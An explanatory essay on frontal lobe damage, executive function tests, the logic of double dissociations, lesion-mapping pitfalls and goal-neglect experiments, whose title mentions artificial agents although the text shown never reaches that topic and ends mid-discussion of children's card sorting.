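# How planning, goal maintenance and general intelligence come apart after brain damage, and what this implies for artificial agents

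## The frontal lobes, executive function and the tests used to study them

The frontal lobes are the part of the cerebral cortex behind the forehead, and neurologists have long connected them with the organization of behavior. Damage there can leave a person unable to hold a job or run a household, even when their knowledge, language and reasoning are intact. Psychologists study such patients partly to help them and partly because the pattern of loss gives clues to what a person needs, besides intelligence, to pursue a goal.

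The best-known modern case is EVR, an accountant. Surgeons removed the orbital and lower medial parts of his frontal cortex on both sides (the areas above the eye sockets and low on the inner face of each hemisphere). *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that his IQ was still over 130 afterwards, and that he scored well even on the kinds of tests clinicians use to detect frontal damage. Yet he could no longer do his job adequately, and fairly simple daily tasks took him hours. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* adds that he divorced twice in two years, drifted through several jobs, and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a partner of questionable repute. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

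A man who reasons that well can presumably work out that two hours is too long to spend choosing a restaurant. He may have lost one further ability, which IQ tests don't measure and which all purposeful action requires. Or "pursuing a goal" may be a loose name for several abilities, any of which can fail while the others survive.

The observation is older than EVR. Leblanc (2019), in *Against the Current*, describes how the Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed much of his own sister's right frontal lobe in December 1928 to treat a tumor. Penfield at first reported no mental symptoms. By 1932 he had come to think that she managed her household less well than before, from "a lack of capacity for planned administration". In 1939 the psychologist Donald Hebb reported on six of Penfield's patients with large frontal removals, and found that their intelligence scores had either improved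 or stayed in the normal range. (Improvement is less odd than it sounds. In a later patient Penfield put it down to the end of the epileptic activity that a scar had caused.)

This pattern certainly occurs, but nobody has a good estimate of how often. Beaumont (2008), in the textbook chapter *The Frontal Lobes*, describes it as common to see patients who score normally on tests of general ability but need supervision around the clock because they leave the stove on, let bills go unpaid, and start things on impulse without finishing them. He suggests that the consulting room hides the problem because the examiner gives clear instructions, controls the procedure and keeps distractions away, and so "acts as the patient's frontal lobes". Published evidence is sparse compared with clinical accounts. Newstead and colleagues screened more than 20,000 search results and found 28 relevant documents.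 Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000. Much of the later literature consists of position articles that cite those few cases or one another.

### Where the prefrontal cortex lies and what damages it

The rear of each frontal lobe controls movement, and on the left side it usually also contains Broca's area, which serves speech. The prefrontal cortex is the part ahead of the movement areas. It has four main divisions, with loose borders:

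- The lateral part covers the outer surface. Researchers connect its upper portion with planning and with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.
- The medial part covers the inner surfaces, where the two hemispheres face each other. Some models give it a role in starting an activity.
- The orbital part lies above the eye sockets. Damage here often changes personality and social conduct.
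- The rostral part, or frontal pole, is the foremost tip (area 10 in Brodmann's numbering of the cortex).

Some authors, including Beaumont, use "prefrontal" only for the lateral region and treat the orbital cortex separately. More often, the term includes the orbital cortex.

Damage to the frontal pole has produced cases that resemble EVR's. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, a 2025 review, describes an architect whose brain damage included the pole. He scored at or above average on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire.

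Stroke, tumor, head injury and dementia cause most frontal lobe damage. A stroke cuts off the blood supply to a region or bleeds into it, usually in an older person. A tumor sometimes grows so slowly that the brain has time to adapt. Road accidents often injure both frontal lobes, and many of the victims are young men. Frontotemporal dementia spreads, so a scan shows only how far it had reached by that date. Surgical removal leaves the clearest boundaries, although the surrounding brain may have been epileptic for years.

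These differences matter because researchers have to study whichever patients are available. Beaumont notes, for example, that patients tend to reach the surgeon with smaller tumors on the left than on the right, because people notice a failing verbal memory sooner than a failing memory for drawings or routes. A study that compares left with right frontal tumors may therefore end up comparing small tumors with large ones.

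### Executive functions and the kinds of intelligence

Executive functions are the processes that organize and control other mental processes to achieve a goal. For example, a cook uses vision and language to read a recipe, but needs executive functions to decide to read it before turning on the oven and to go back to it after the phone rings.

Psychologists disagree about how many executive functions there are. The most influential count comes from Akira Miyake and colleagues, who in 2000 gave healthy people a set of tasks and used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find which scores rose and fell together. They found three abilities: shifting between tasks or rules, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting a habitual response. The three correlated moderately, so they share something, but no single factor accounted for all the scores. The researchers had chosen these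 three functions in advance, so their list omits planning, remembering to do something later and getting started at all, which may matter more for a patient like EVR.

General intelligence, or g, is the common factor that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on all the others. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems. Crystallized intelligence is performance that depends on acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, and it often holds up after brain damage that lowers fluid intelligence. Many standard IQ tests mix the two, so a high IQ after an injury does not by itself show that fluid intelligence survived. This complicates the puzzle of EVR, especially because many kinds of demanding tasks activate a shared set of frontal and parietal regions, the multiple-demand network.

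### From "frontal lobe syndrome" to "dysexecutive syndrome"

Clinicians used to call this cluster of problems the frontal lobe syndrome. The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson disliked the term because it covered a shapeless group of deficits with different causes and sites of damage, and because it built an anatomical claim into what should have been a description of behavior. They proposed "dysexecutive syndrome" for a cluster of failures in organizing behavior, which left the location of the damage open. In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Baddeley (2021) recalls that several journals rejected their short paper on the subject, and that each time the referees split evenly between those who thought the distinction obvious and those who thought it obviously wrong. He and Wilson finally got the term into print in the title of a case report, *Frontal amnesia and the dysexecutive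 syndrome* (Baddeley and Wilson, 1988).

The change mattered because some patients have disorganized behavior and healthy frontal lobes, while others have frontal damage and orderly behavior. The old name ruled out both kinds of patient by definition.

The patient in that report, RJ, had damage to both frontal lobes, and his scores illustrate severe failure on the classic tests. On card sorting he never mastered a single rule, and 43 of his 45 errors were repetitions of a response that had already stopped working. He produced no words when asked for ones beginning with S or V, and only one when asked for animals. He still had the knowledge, and readily answered "kangaroo" when the examiner asked for an Australian animal that hops. RJ also had dense amnesia and some perceptual trouble, so Baddeley drew only limited theoretical conclusions from him.

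### The tests

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the patient sorts cards that vary in the color, shape and number of their figures. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong", so the patient has to discover the sorting rule. Once the patient has learned it, the examiner changes it without warning. The characteristic failure is perseveration, continuing to sort by the old rule after it has stopped working.

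In a verbal fluency test, the patient has a fixed time, usually a minute, to say as many words as possible that begin with a given letter or belong to a category such as fruit and vegetables. Beaumont gives about 15 words beginning with S as a normal score, against four or five for a patient with a deficit.

In the Stroop test, the patient sees color names printed in ink of another color, such as "red" in green ink, and has to name the ink color. Everyone slows down because reading is the stronger habit. Some patients with frontal damage cannot suppress the reading at all.

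In Part B of the Trail Making Test, the patient joins numbers and letters scattered on a sheet in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as quickly as possible. Part A has only numbers, so the extra time on Part B roughly measures how much switching slows the patient.

The other two are tests of fluid intelligence. Each item of Raven's Matrices is a grid of abstract figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes the pattern. Cattell's Culture Fair test also uses abstract drawings, but it has several kinds of problem, including continuing a series, finding the odd one out and completing a matrix. Both tests keep words and school knowledge to a minimum, so they are more useful than a vocabulary-heavy IQ test for testing whether a patient can still handle new kinds of problem.

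### Whether executive tests pick out frontal damage

Many clinicians have treated the first four of these as "frontal" tests. If that is right, patients with damage at the front of the brain should do worse on them than patients with damage further back. *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing* (Basso, Bosio and colleagues, 2025) looked for that difference in 28 patients. Sixteen had anterior damage (in the frontal lobes, the tip of the temporal lobe, or both), six had posterior damage, and six had both anterior and posterior damage. All had scored in the normal range on Raven's Matrices and on a brief screening test for cognitive impairment. The researchers took 25 measures of executive function, 14 of them from planning tasks, and six control measures such as reaction time and recall of a story.

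Before correction for multiple comparisons, a few differences appeared, and most counted against the frontal hypothesis. The anterior group did better than one or both of the other groups at remembering items through a distraction, at visual search and at a maze test of planning. Only one difference remained after correction. When planning errands on a city map, the posterior patients consulted the list of destinations less than half as often as the anterior patients. Basso and colleagues think this difference may well be due to chance too.

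The paper concludes that the tests are not specific enough to tell lesion sites apart, and that executive functions are less closely tied to the frontal lobes than most people assume. The first conclusion agrees with earlier reviews of card sorting, which found that damage outside the frontal lobes can also produce poor scores. But 28 patients are too few to support the second. With six people in a group, even large differences can miss statistical significance, as when the posterior patients took about two minutes longer than the anterior patients on Trail Making B. No healthy people took the tests, so the data cannot show whether all three groups were impaired or none was. The analysis also left out eleven more patients because too many of their scores were missing, mostly after they had trouble with verbal instructions. Although the paper lists card sorting and the Stroop test among its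 methods, it reports no results for either.

Baddeley describes a study in which he and his colleagues tested 32 patients with frontal damage, half of whom showed disturbed behavior in daily life. Card sorting and verbal fluency scores did not distinguish the two groups, but the patients with disturbed behavior had significantly more trouble doing two things at once. If Basso and colleagues are right, a score on a classic test is a poor guide to where the damage is, and Baddeley's study suggests that it is also a poor guide to how the patient lives. EVR, for example, had good scores even though his career was ruined, and three patients whom Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described in 1991 were much like him.

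It is therefore better to consider the capacities separately than to combine them in a single "executive" score. Suppose a man has invited friends to dinner at seven. He has to know the requirements, including that one guest eats no meat. He has to plan the order of the steps in advance. He has to follow the plan while three dishes need his attention. He has to act after a delay, taking the bread out at twenty to seven after an hour spent on other things. He has to resist cues, so that seeing a screwdriver on the counter does not lead him to start repairing a drawer. He has to start without being told and persist until the food is on the table. General intelligence is harder to classify, because it may be a seventh capacity or something that most of the other six depend on.

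## What counts as evidence that two capacities are separate

To find out whether two capacities are separate in the brain, and not just in how we describe them, neuropsychologists look for dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. In a single dissociation, one patient does badly on one test and normally on another. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955, while trying to establish whether part of the brain served vision in particular.

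Suppose there are two tests, one of planning and one of remembering to run an errand later. Each has a maximum score of 20, and healthy people almost always score at least 15 on both. Here are invented scores for two patients:

| | Planning test | Errand test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 18 | 7 |
| Patient B | 6 | 17 |

Patient A's results alone are a single dissociation. They don't establish that A has lost a separate capacity for remembering errands, because the errand test may simply be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities need the knee, but running demands more of it. The same doubt arises when a patient can state a rule but doesn't follow it, because answering a question may be easier than acting.

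Patient B's scores are much harder to explain this way. Suppose that both tests depend on a single resource, and that losing some of it never improves a score. B scores ten points higher than A on the errand test, which would mean B has more of the resource, but twelve points lower on the planning test, which would mean B has less.

This argument requires each patient to outscore the other on one of the tests. The psychologist Tim Shallice showed in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* that it isn't enough for the patients to differ in which test they do better on. The philosopher Martin Davies sets out the reasoning in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Suppose planning survives mild damage and then collapses, while memory for errands declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 18 on planning and 13 on errands, and a severely injured patient 4 and 9. The first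 patient does better on planning and the second on errands, but the first outscores the second on both tests, so different amounts of damage to a single system could explain all four scores. Shallice calls this a resource artefact.

Two patients show how a double dissociation between short-term and long-term memory can challenge a theory. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits in order, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. KF, who had damage to the left parietal lobe, could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned pairs of words as well as healthy people do. The leading theory at the time was that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, so a patient like KF should not have existed. Davies recounts that when Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to her colleague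 Shallice, he told her that such a patient was impossible. They later published the case together.

### Assumptions behind the inference

Inferring how a healthy mind works from a damaged one further requires assuming, among other things, that damage removes components without adding new ones, so that whatever remains works as it did before. Psychologists call this subtractivity. It allows for patients finding new ways to do old tasks with parts they already had, but these workarounds can still mislead. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, asks the reader to imagine one person with an injured right hand and another with injured legs. The first can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left hand. The second can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. This is a double dissociation, even though both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand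 and differ only in which injury a person can work around.

Another assumption is that A and B had the same basic mental architecture as everyone else before their injuries. People who share an architecture can still differ greatly in ability, so B may always have been very bad at planning. Researchers seldom have test scores from before an injury, so they estimate them, often with the National Adult Reading Test, in which people read irregularly spelled words aloud. The test gives a rough idea of a patient's earlier general ability, but not of how well the patient could plan.

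The most troublesome assumption in studying executive functions is that each test mainly measures the capacity it is named after. Every executive test also requires the patient to perceive the materials, remember the instructions and respond in time. In one common version of the Stroop test, the score is the number of ink colors the patient names correctly in two minutes. A low score could mean that the patient can't suppress reading, but it could also mean poor color vision, slow speech or difficulty finding color names. Beaumont lists inferring a single underlying deficit from poor performance on a complex task among the main difficulties of lesion research.

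Impure tests can even produce a double dissociation between capacities they weren't meant to measure. If the planning test uses beads on pegs and the errand test uses spoken instructions, B may have a problem with spatial layout and A with verbal memory. Their scores would still cross over, but not because of planning or errands. Researchers can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by giving simpler control tasks, excluding patients with poor vision or language, using several different tests of the same capacity, or comparing patients with healthy people of equal fluid intelligence.

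### Shallice's defense and Plaut's network

Shallice (1991) defends the method in *Précis of From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* while acknowledging most of these problems. He lists differences in the resources that tasks need, differences between people before injury, and reorganization after it as possible sources of error. He advises relying on cases where the gap between the two scores is very large or the better score is fully normal. He also argues that theories based on patients agree well with theories based on healthy people in short-term memory, reading, writing, speech and visual perception, which would be unlikely if the dissociations were mostly artefacts.

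This argument is good for those five fields but weaker for executive functions, where there was less independent theory to agree with. Shallice thought that dissociations extended to what he called supervisory functions, but he treated that evidence as additional support rather than as one of his detailed tests of convergence.

He also gave a counterexample to any strict rule that a double dissociation proves two systems are separate. Two people with blind patches in different parts of the visual field form a perfect double dissociation, because each sees where the other can't, yet nobody would say they had lost different mental systems. But as of 1988 he saw no sign that two lesions in a properly distributed network, which spreads its processing over many units, could produce a strong double dissociation.

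Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, answered with a neural network that he and Shallice had built. It converted the spellings of 40 words into meanings and the meanings into pronunciations. According to Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), the network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with groups of ten units in between. Some of these were "clean-up" units, which correct a meaning that is only roughly right. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones.

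Plaut's network used the same connections for every word, but concrete words depended more on its clean-up units for meaning. When Plaut cut connections leading from the letters, the network mainly lost abstract words. When he cut connections to the clean-up units, it mainly lost concrete words. Real patients show the same contrast. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. A neuropsychologist who saw only these scores might well infer a separate module for each kind of word, although the network produced the same contrast without separate modules.

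Bullinaria thinks this is mostly a dispute about terminology. The two sets of connections have different functions, so damaging them unsurprisingly has different effects, and one could call them modules. He also warns that a single unit can act as a module in very small networks, and that many apparent double dissociations disappear in larger ones. Even so, he found that damage spread across a whole network could produce a strong double dissociation if one set of items was more regular and the other more frequent.

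Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler design, with one layer for letters and one for meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random to create 100 simulated patients. When damage among the meaning units hurt one kind of word more, it was always concrete words. Damage between letters and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite, so one type of damage in one place was enough to produce both halves of a double dissociation.

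This result is less decisive than it sounds because the researchers counted any copy that did worse on one type of word than on the other, whereas a study of patients should require a difference too large to be chance. Among 100 noisy copies, some will probably do worse on each type. The same problem can arise in studies of patients. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), argue from a similar model that apparent double dissociations can be the two tails of a bell curve. A clinic that sees hundreds of people and publishes the two most striking cases is sampling from those tails.

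I would not conclude from Plaut that double dissociations are worthless, since the damage did reveal a real division of labor in his network.

The division was between finding a word's meaning and cleaning it up, not between abstract and concrete words. A dissociation between planning and remembering errands might likewise come from two processes that each contribute to both abilities.

### Single patients and groups

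Averaging over many patients reduces reliance on a clinic's most striking cases, which can mislead, but it can also hide differences between patients. A and B average 12 on both planning and errands, which looks like one moderate, general impairment that neither patient has. Davies quotes the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza's argument that averaging makes sense only if every patient has the same damage in all the respects that matter to the theory. Researchers can't know this in advance, even when the patients share a diagnosis.

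Group studies are also subject to the kind of selection bias that affects comparisons of left and right tumors. Beaumont notes that soldiers shot through the temporal or parietal region are more likely to die than those shot through the frontal region. Those who survive temporal or parietal wounds may therefore have unusually mild ones, which would make frontal damage look worse by comparison than it is.

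Whether to study a single patient or a group depends on the claim. One carefully tested patient can refute the claim that an ability never survives without another, as KF did. But one patient can't show how common the pattern is, and is a poor guide to where the critical damage lies. A case series is a useful compromise, in which researchers give many patients the same tests but analyze each patient's results separately.

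### Why strokes mislead about location

Researchers often use lesion-deficit mapping to find which part of the brain an ability depends on. They scan many patients, divide the brain images into small cubes called voxels, and check for each voxel whether patients with damage there score worse than patients without it. The standard version treats each voxel as independent of the others. Strokes violate this assumption because a blocked artery cuts off blood to all the tissue it supplies. If an ability depends on one area, and strokes there nearly always damage an adjacent area too, the adjacent area can look just as important.

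Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how far the standard analysis of brain lesions misplaces an ability. Using scans of 581 stroke patients, they supposed that an ability depended on a single voxel, labeled every patient with damage there as impaired, and compared the location the analysis found with the true one. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels. The analysis was off by 15.7 mm on average, enough to put an ability in the wrong lobe, and the errors tended to follow the arteries. Adding patients doesn't help, because they have the same arteries, and a second team would get the same wrong answer.

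In another simulation, damage to either of two areas, one frontal and one parietal, caused the deficit. The standard method placed the cause mostly outside both areas, around the upper part of the temporal lobe. A method that analyzed the whole pattern of damage correctly identified both areas, but Mah and colleagues estimate that such methods need hundreds or thousands of patients. Many older claims about which frontal region serves which executive function are based on a few dozen patients.

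### Why brain imaging does not show necessity

Functional imaging avoids the problem with arteries because researchers can scan healthy people. It measures changes in blood oxygen to show which regions become more active during a task. But a region can be active without the task depending on it, just as a car's brake lights come on whenever the driver brakes, though the car can stop without them. Chater adds that two tasks with different centers of activity may still share nearly all their machinery.

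The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each frontal lobe, is a good test case. It reliably becomes more active during the Stroop test. According to an influential theory, it detects conflict between responses, such as reading the word "red" and naming its green ink, so that other regions can resolve the conflict. If the theory is right, damage to this region should lower Stroop scores.

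Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, looked for this effect in 176 patients with a stroke or tumor on one side of the brain, 102 with mainly frontal damage and 74 with mainly posterior damage. They also tested 81 healthy people. Everyone took a two-minute, 112-word version of the Stroop test. They mapped the results with a method that separates the effect of damage on scores from the tendency of neighboring areas to be damaged together.

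Patients with left frontal damage did worse than healthy people and than patients with right frontal or posterior damage. The map linked poor scores to the outer side of the left frontal lobe, not to the anterior cingulate. Adding the cingulate to a statistical model of the scores made the model worse.

A negative result like this could mean only that too few patients had cingulate damage. To check, the researchers applied the same method to verbal fluency scores for the letter S. That map included medial frontal areas, among them part of the anterior cingulate. So an effect there was detectable in this sample, at least for one task.

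However, every patient had damage on one side only, and the intact cingulate on the other side may have been enough to do the Stroop test. Cipolotti and colleagues cite an earlier study of 15 patients whose surgeons had deliberately damaged the cingulate on both sides, in which patients with larger lesions had worse Stroop scores. The new study is therefore good evidence that people can do the test with one cingulate damaged, but weaker evidence that they can do it with both damaged. Parashkev Nachev co-wrote both this paper and the one by Mah and colleagues, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the analysis.

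### From a dissociation to a claim about capacities

Davies argues that a double dissociation never proves that two components are separate. Like other scientific evidence, it supports a theory if that theory explains it better than rival theories do, and how much support it gives depends on which rivals remain. Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. We know enough about digestion to have a better explanation than separate digestive systems for the two foods, but we know much less about planning.

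Showing that two capacities can fail separately takes less evidence than showing that they depend on separate modules. If the tests are reasonably pure, and one patient scores clearly worse on planning while another scores clearly worse on memory for errands, then each capacity can fail while the other survives. This holds whether the brain has two modules, one network with an uneven division of labor, or some other organization. It's also what a patient's family needs to know, for example whether a man who can plan a dinner will remember to take the bread out of the oven.

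## Goal neglect, or knowing a requirement without acting on it

Some patients with frontal damage know what they should be doing and say so, but don't do it. Neither planning nor memory seems to be the trouble. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand whenever a light came on. Duncan and Baddeley, in *The central executive component of working memory*, recount that a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but make no attempt to raise it. Baddeley had described another patient, who had scissors and string and had been told not to cut yet. The patient began cutting at once and, when someone pointed out the mistake, carried on while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

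The Montreal psychologist Brenda Milner reported a similar mismatch on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in 1963. According to *A goal activation approach to the study of executive function* (Nieuwenhuis, Broerse and colleagues, 2004), her patients with frontal lobe damage might keep sorting by an old rule while saying that they should give it up.

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) define goal neglect as disregard of a task requirement that the person has understood and remembered. They write that, to the person, it is as though the requirement "slips the subject's mind".

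Duncan and Baddeley explain goal neglect as a failure in choosing between goals. At any moment a person has many possible goals. Some follow from what the person is already trying to do, and others come from the surroundings, as when someone goes into the kitchen to make breakfast and finds that the cat has let a bird loose. An experimenter's instructions also supply goals, and people normally choose these easily because they expect to do as they are told in an experiment. A patient who states the rule but ignores it has evidently failed to choose the goal of following it.

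### The letter-monitoring task

Luria's and Milner's observations were occasional and unpredictable, so John Duncan, a psychologist in Cambridge, looked for a task that would produce neglect more reliably. The 1996 paper made the task well known, but he and Baddeley had already described an early version in their report, which dates from around the end of 1991. A trial goes like this:

1. The screen shows WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT for one second.
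2. Pairs of characters, either letters or digits, flash up side by side. Each pair lasts a fifth of a second, with a gap of the same length before the next. The person reads aloud the letters on the chosen side and ignores everything else.
3. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign flashes in the center. Plus means "watch right from now on" and minus means "watch left", whichever side the person has been watching.
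4. Three more pairs follow, and the last two are letters.

If the on-screen instruction is to watch left and the sign is a plus, someone who follows every rule reads five letters from the left and then two from the right, while someone who neglects the sign reads all seven from the left. The stream of characters lasts less than six seconds.

To make sure everyone knew the rule about the sign, Duncan and Baddeley asked each person after a practice trial what to do on seeing a plus and on seeing a minus. They repeated the rule and the practice until the answers were right. They left a sheet marked PLUS on the table to the person's right and one marked MINUS to the left, and they asked for the rule again after the first 12 trials.

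The first 90 people to take the test were healthy adults aged 29 to 47. All of them stated the rule correctly after those 12 trials, but 15 had ignored the sign throughout, and 14 of those 15 had stayed on the side where they started. The researchers scored the trials in three groups of four. To pass a group, a person had to get right at least one trial that required a switch and at least one that didn't. Seventy-three people passed at least two groups, 15 passed none, and only two passed exactly one.

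At least seven of the 15 seem to have been able to change sides fast enough, because they began to follow the sign early in the second set of 12 trials and then kept it up. By then everyone had repeated the rule aloud, and half also had to answer questions after each trial about which sign they had seen and which side they had watched. The questions helped more, but some people improved after only repeating the rule. In a separate group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenter eventually pointed out every error, and by the end all 41 were using the sign correctly, so they had been able to do it all along.

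### Neglect, Culture Fair scores and frontal damage

The 90 adults also took Cattell's Culture Fair test. Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the population average showed neglect, and no one who scored more than one standard deviation above it did. Few people scored at either extreme, so the correlation between neglect and Culture Fair errors was only .38. In the older group it was .54. Vocabulary scores in that group had almost no relation to neglect (.05), which suggests that neglect comes from difficulty handling something new rather than difficulty understanding words.

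Duncan and Baddeley point out that a Culture Fair item, like the letter task, contains several requirements, which may explain why puzzles about abstract shapes predict whether someone obeys a plus sign. The right answer might have to fit one pattern in shape, another in elongation and a third in shading, and a person who overlooks one of them will choose wrongly. The test-taker has to find these requirements unaided, whereas in the letter task the experimenter states them. In both tasks, the person has to apply each requirement while dealing with the others.

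Duncan and Baddeley gave the letter task to seven people with head injuries mainly to the frontal lobes, two of whom also had some damage elsewhere. Five neglected the sign. That is a far higher proportion than the one in six among the 90 healthy adults, but those adults weren't matched to the patients for age and background. Culture Fair scores didn't fully separate the patients who neglected the sign from those who followed it. The two who followed it had IQs of 94 and 96. Four of those who neglected it scored between 76 and 91, but the fifth scored 97.

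The 1996 paper made a better comparison, between patients with frontal damage and patients with parietal damage. According to Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, neglect was markedly more common in the frontal patients, while the parietal patients neglected the sign no more often than matched healthy people. Older adults showed more neglect than younger ones, but less than the frontal patients. Duncan and colleagues found that neglect depended on novelty, weak feedback about errors, and several requirements at once. They concluded that g largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobe, a much broader claim than one task can support.

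### Why extra instructions matter

Having several requirements at once could cause neglect either because a person has too much to do when the sign appears or because they had too much to take in when the experimenter explained the task.

An experiment in the 1991 report gave tentative support to the second explanation. Thirty-eight people did the letter task while also watching for dots above or below the characters and pressing a key when they saw one. Half heard the dot instructions before the letter instructions, and half heard them after. Both groups did the same tasks, but those who heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.2 early dots in the first set of trials, compared with 6.6 for those who heard about them last. Everyone could state the dot rule afterwards. The groups were small, and Duncan and Baddeley wanted to see the result replicated. The order of instruction also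 made no difference to neglect of the plus and minus signs.

Duncan and other colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2008. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes one of the tasks. Each trial showed two digits, each inside a colored shape. If the shapes matched in color or in form, but not both, the person had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, the person had to do nothing.

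One group learned only these rules. The other group also learned, and practiced, to add the digits and say the total if they appeared without shapes. The experimenters then told the second group that no digits without shapes would appear in the main part of the experiment, and none did. Both groups therefore did the same task, but the group with the extra instruction was much more likely to neglect a rule. Typically, when the shapes matched in both color and form, people pressed a key as if only one feature had matched. Many of them could state the correct rule afterwards.

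Goal neglect differs from ordinary overload, which depends on what a person is doing at the time. Talking on the phone makes it harder to drive, but having learned to use the phone an hour earlier does not. Duncan and his colleagues proposed that people assemble instructions into a "task model", a mental representation of everything the task requires. The model has limited capacity, so adding rules can weaken how others are represented, and a weakly represented rule may never influence behavior.

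Bhandari and Duncan found that the effect of an extra rule depends on which part of the task it belongs to, so the total number of rules isn't all that matters. They gave 32 people aged 40 to 67 a series of tasks, each consisting of two unrelated sub-tasks. In one sub-task, the screen showed a motorbike with two boxes below it, each containing a letter. The person had to touch the box with the lower-case letter, unless there was a dot beneath it, in which case they had to touch the dot. The dot rule applied on a quarter of the trials.

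In the complex version, four pictures appeared, and two more rules determined which picture to use. A plus or minus sign showed which side of the screen to use, and the person had to choose the motorbike on that side, not the car. The other sub-task had the same structure but used different materials, such as pictures of books. Trials from the two sub-tasks came in random order, and people had up to 20 seconds to respond.

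The additional rules made people worse at following the dot rule, or its equivalent, when those rules were part of the same sub-task. Adding them to the other sub-task made no measurable difference. It also made little difference whether people had to use the additional rules on a given trial. People who had learned the complex version got 84% of the exceptional trials right when they saw only one picture, and so had nothing to choose between, and 81% right when they saw all four. That difference is small enough to be chance.

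Bhandari and Duncan infer that people divide instructions into parts and retrieve the part they need, which becomes harder as that part contains more rules. This could also explain the 2008 result, since the unused rule about adding concerned the same digits as the other rules. Bhandari and Duncan also found that neglect developed and stabilised over the first few trials. This timing suggests that rules lose their influence when people first try to act on the instructions, rather than while they are still listening to them, as the 2008 account had assumed.

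Load at the moment of action may still matter in some tasks. Biondo's 2018 thesis, *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, which Duncan supervised, reported mixed results. Making the task harder during performance seemed to increase neglect only when the difficulty closely concerned the signal that people had to notice. Neglect early in a task looked like a failure to set up the rules, while later neglect looked more like a failure to keep watching for the signal. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues note that later studies did not replicate a 1996 finding that people stop neglecting a requirement once they have acted on it correctly. Goal neglect may therefore cover both failing to establish a goal and failing to maintain it.

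### Forgetting, misunderstanding, unwillingness and failed inhibition

Forgetting explains some apparent neglect. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) gave 88 people two tasks with five rules each, after checking that they could say how to respond in every case. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if the person got less than a quarter of the relevant trials right, which happened 28% of the time. In 65% of these cases the person could still state the rule at the end, but in the other 35% they may have forgotten it. Similarly, in Bhandari and Duncan's study, faulty memory of the rules could explain nine of the 30 cases in which someone got half or fewer of the exceptional trials right.

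But forgetting doesn't explain the link with intelligence. When Duncan and colleagues excluded the rules each person misdescribed at the end of the 2012 study, the correlation between following the rules and Culture Fair scores stayed at .57.

Misunderstanding is less likely, because people in all these experiments had to show that they knew the rules before they began. They could still mix up the rules later. In eight of Bhandari and Duncan's 30 cases, people mostly used a response from the other sub-task or an earlier task. Only 11 cases were mainly plain neglect, with people treating the exceptional trials as ordinary ones.

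Unwillingness is harder to rule out. The people who ignored the plus and minus signs still read the letters, skipped the digits and started on the correct side, so they hadn't given up on the task. But they might have found the sign a nuisance and ignored it until the experimenter complained. The 2008 experiment is better evidence against unwillingness, because it is hard to see why hearing about extra trials that never came would make people less willing to follow a rule on the trials they were given.

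In failed inhibition, a person tries to follow the rule but can't suppress a stronger response. This could well explain the behavior of Baddeley's patient with the scissors, and perhaps that of Milner's card sorters. It poorly explains the behavior of Luria's patient, who had no obvious rival response to suppress. It also fails to explain one of Bhandari and Duncan's results. In ten of the 19 cases of very poor performance on ordinary trials, people mostly gave the exceptional response. Three quarters of the trials were ordinary, so these people can't have been giving in to the more common response.

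Goal neglect may explain some errors that psychologists usually attribute to weak inhibition. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite evidence that the Stroop effect, the slowing caused by a conflicting color word, shrinks when the words appear faster or when more of them conflict with their ink color. These changes could help someone whose attention to the instruction to name the ink color tends to drift, but they shouldn't help someone who is unable to suppress reading.

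However, across four experiments, Carroll and Bright (2016) found that fluid intelligence was more closely related to performance when a task contained conflicting responses than when it didn't.

### The challenge from children's card sorting

The strongest challenge to the idea that people can know a rule without acting on it comes from research on three-year-olds. In a typical experiment, a child sorts cards by shape and is then told to sort them by color instead. Many children keep sorting by shape even though they correctly answer questions about the new rule, so their behavior resembles that of Milner's patients.

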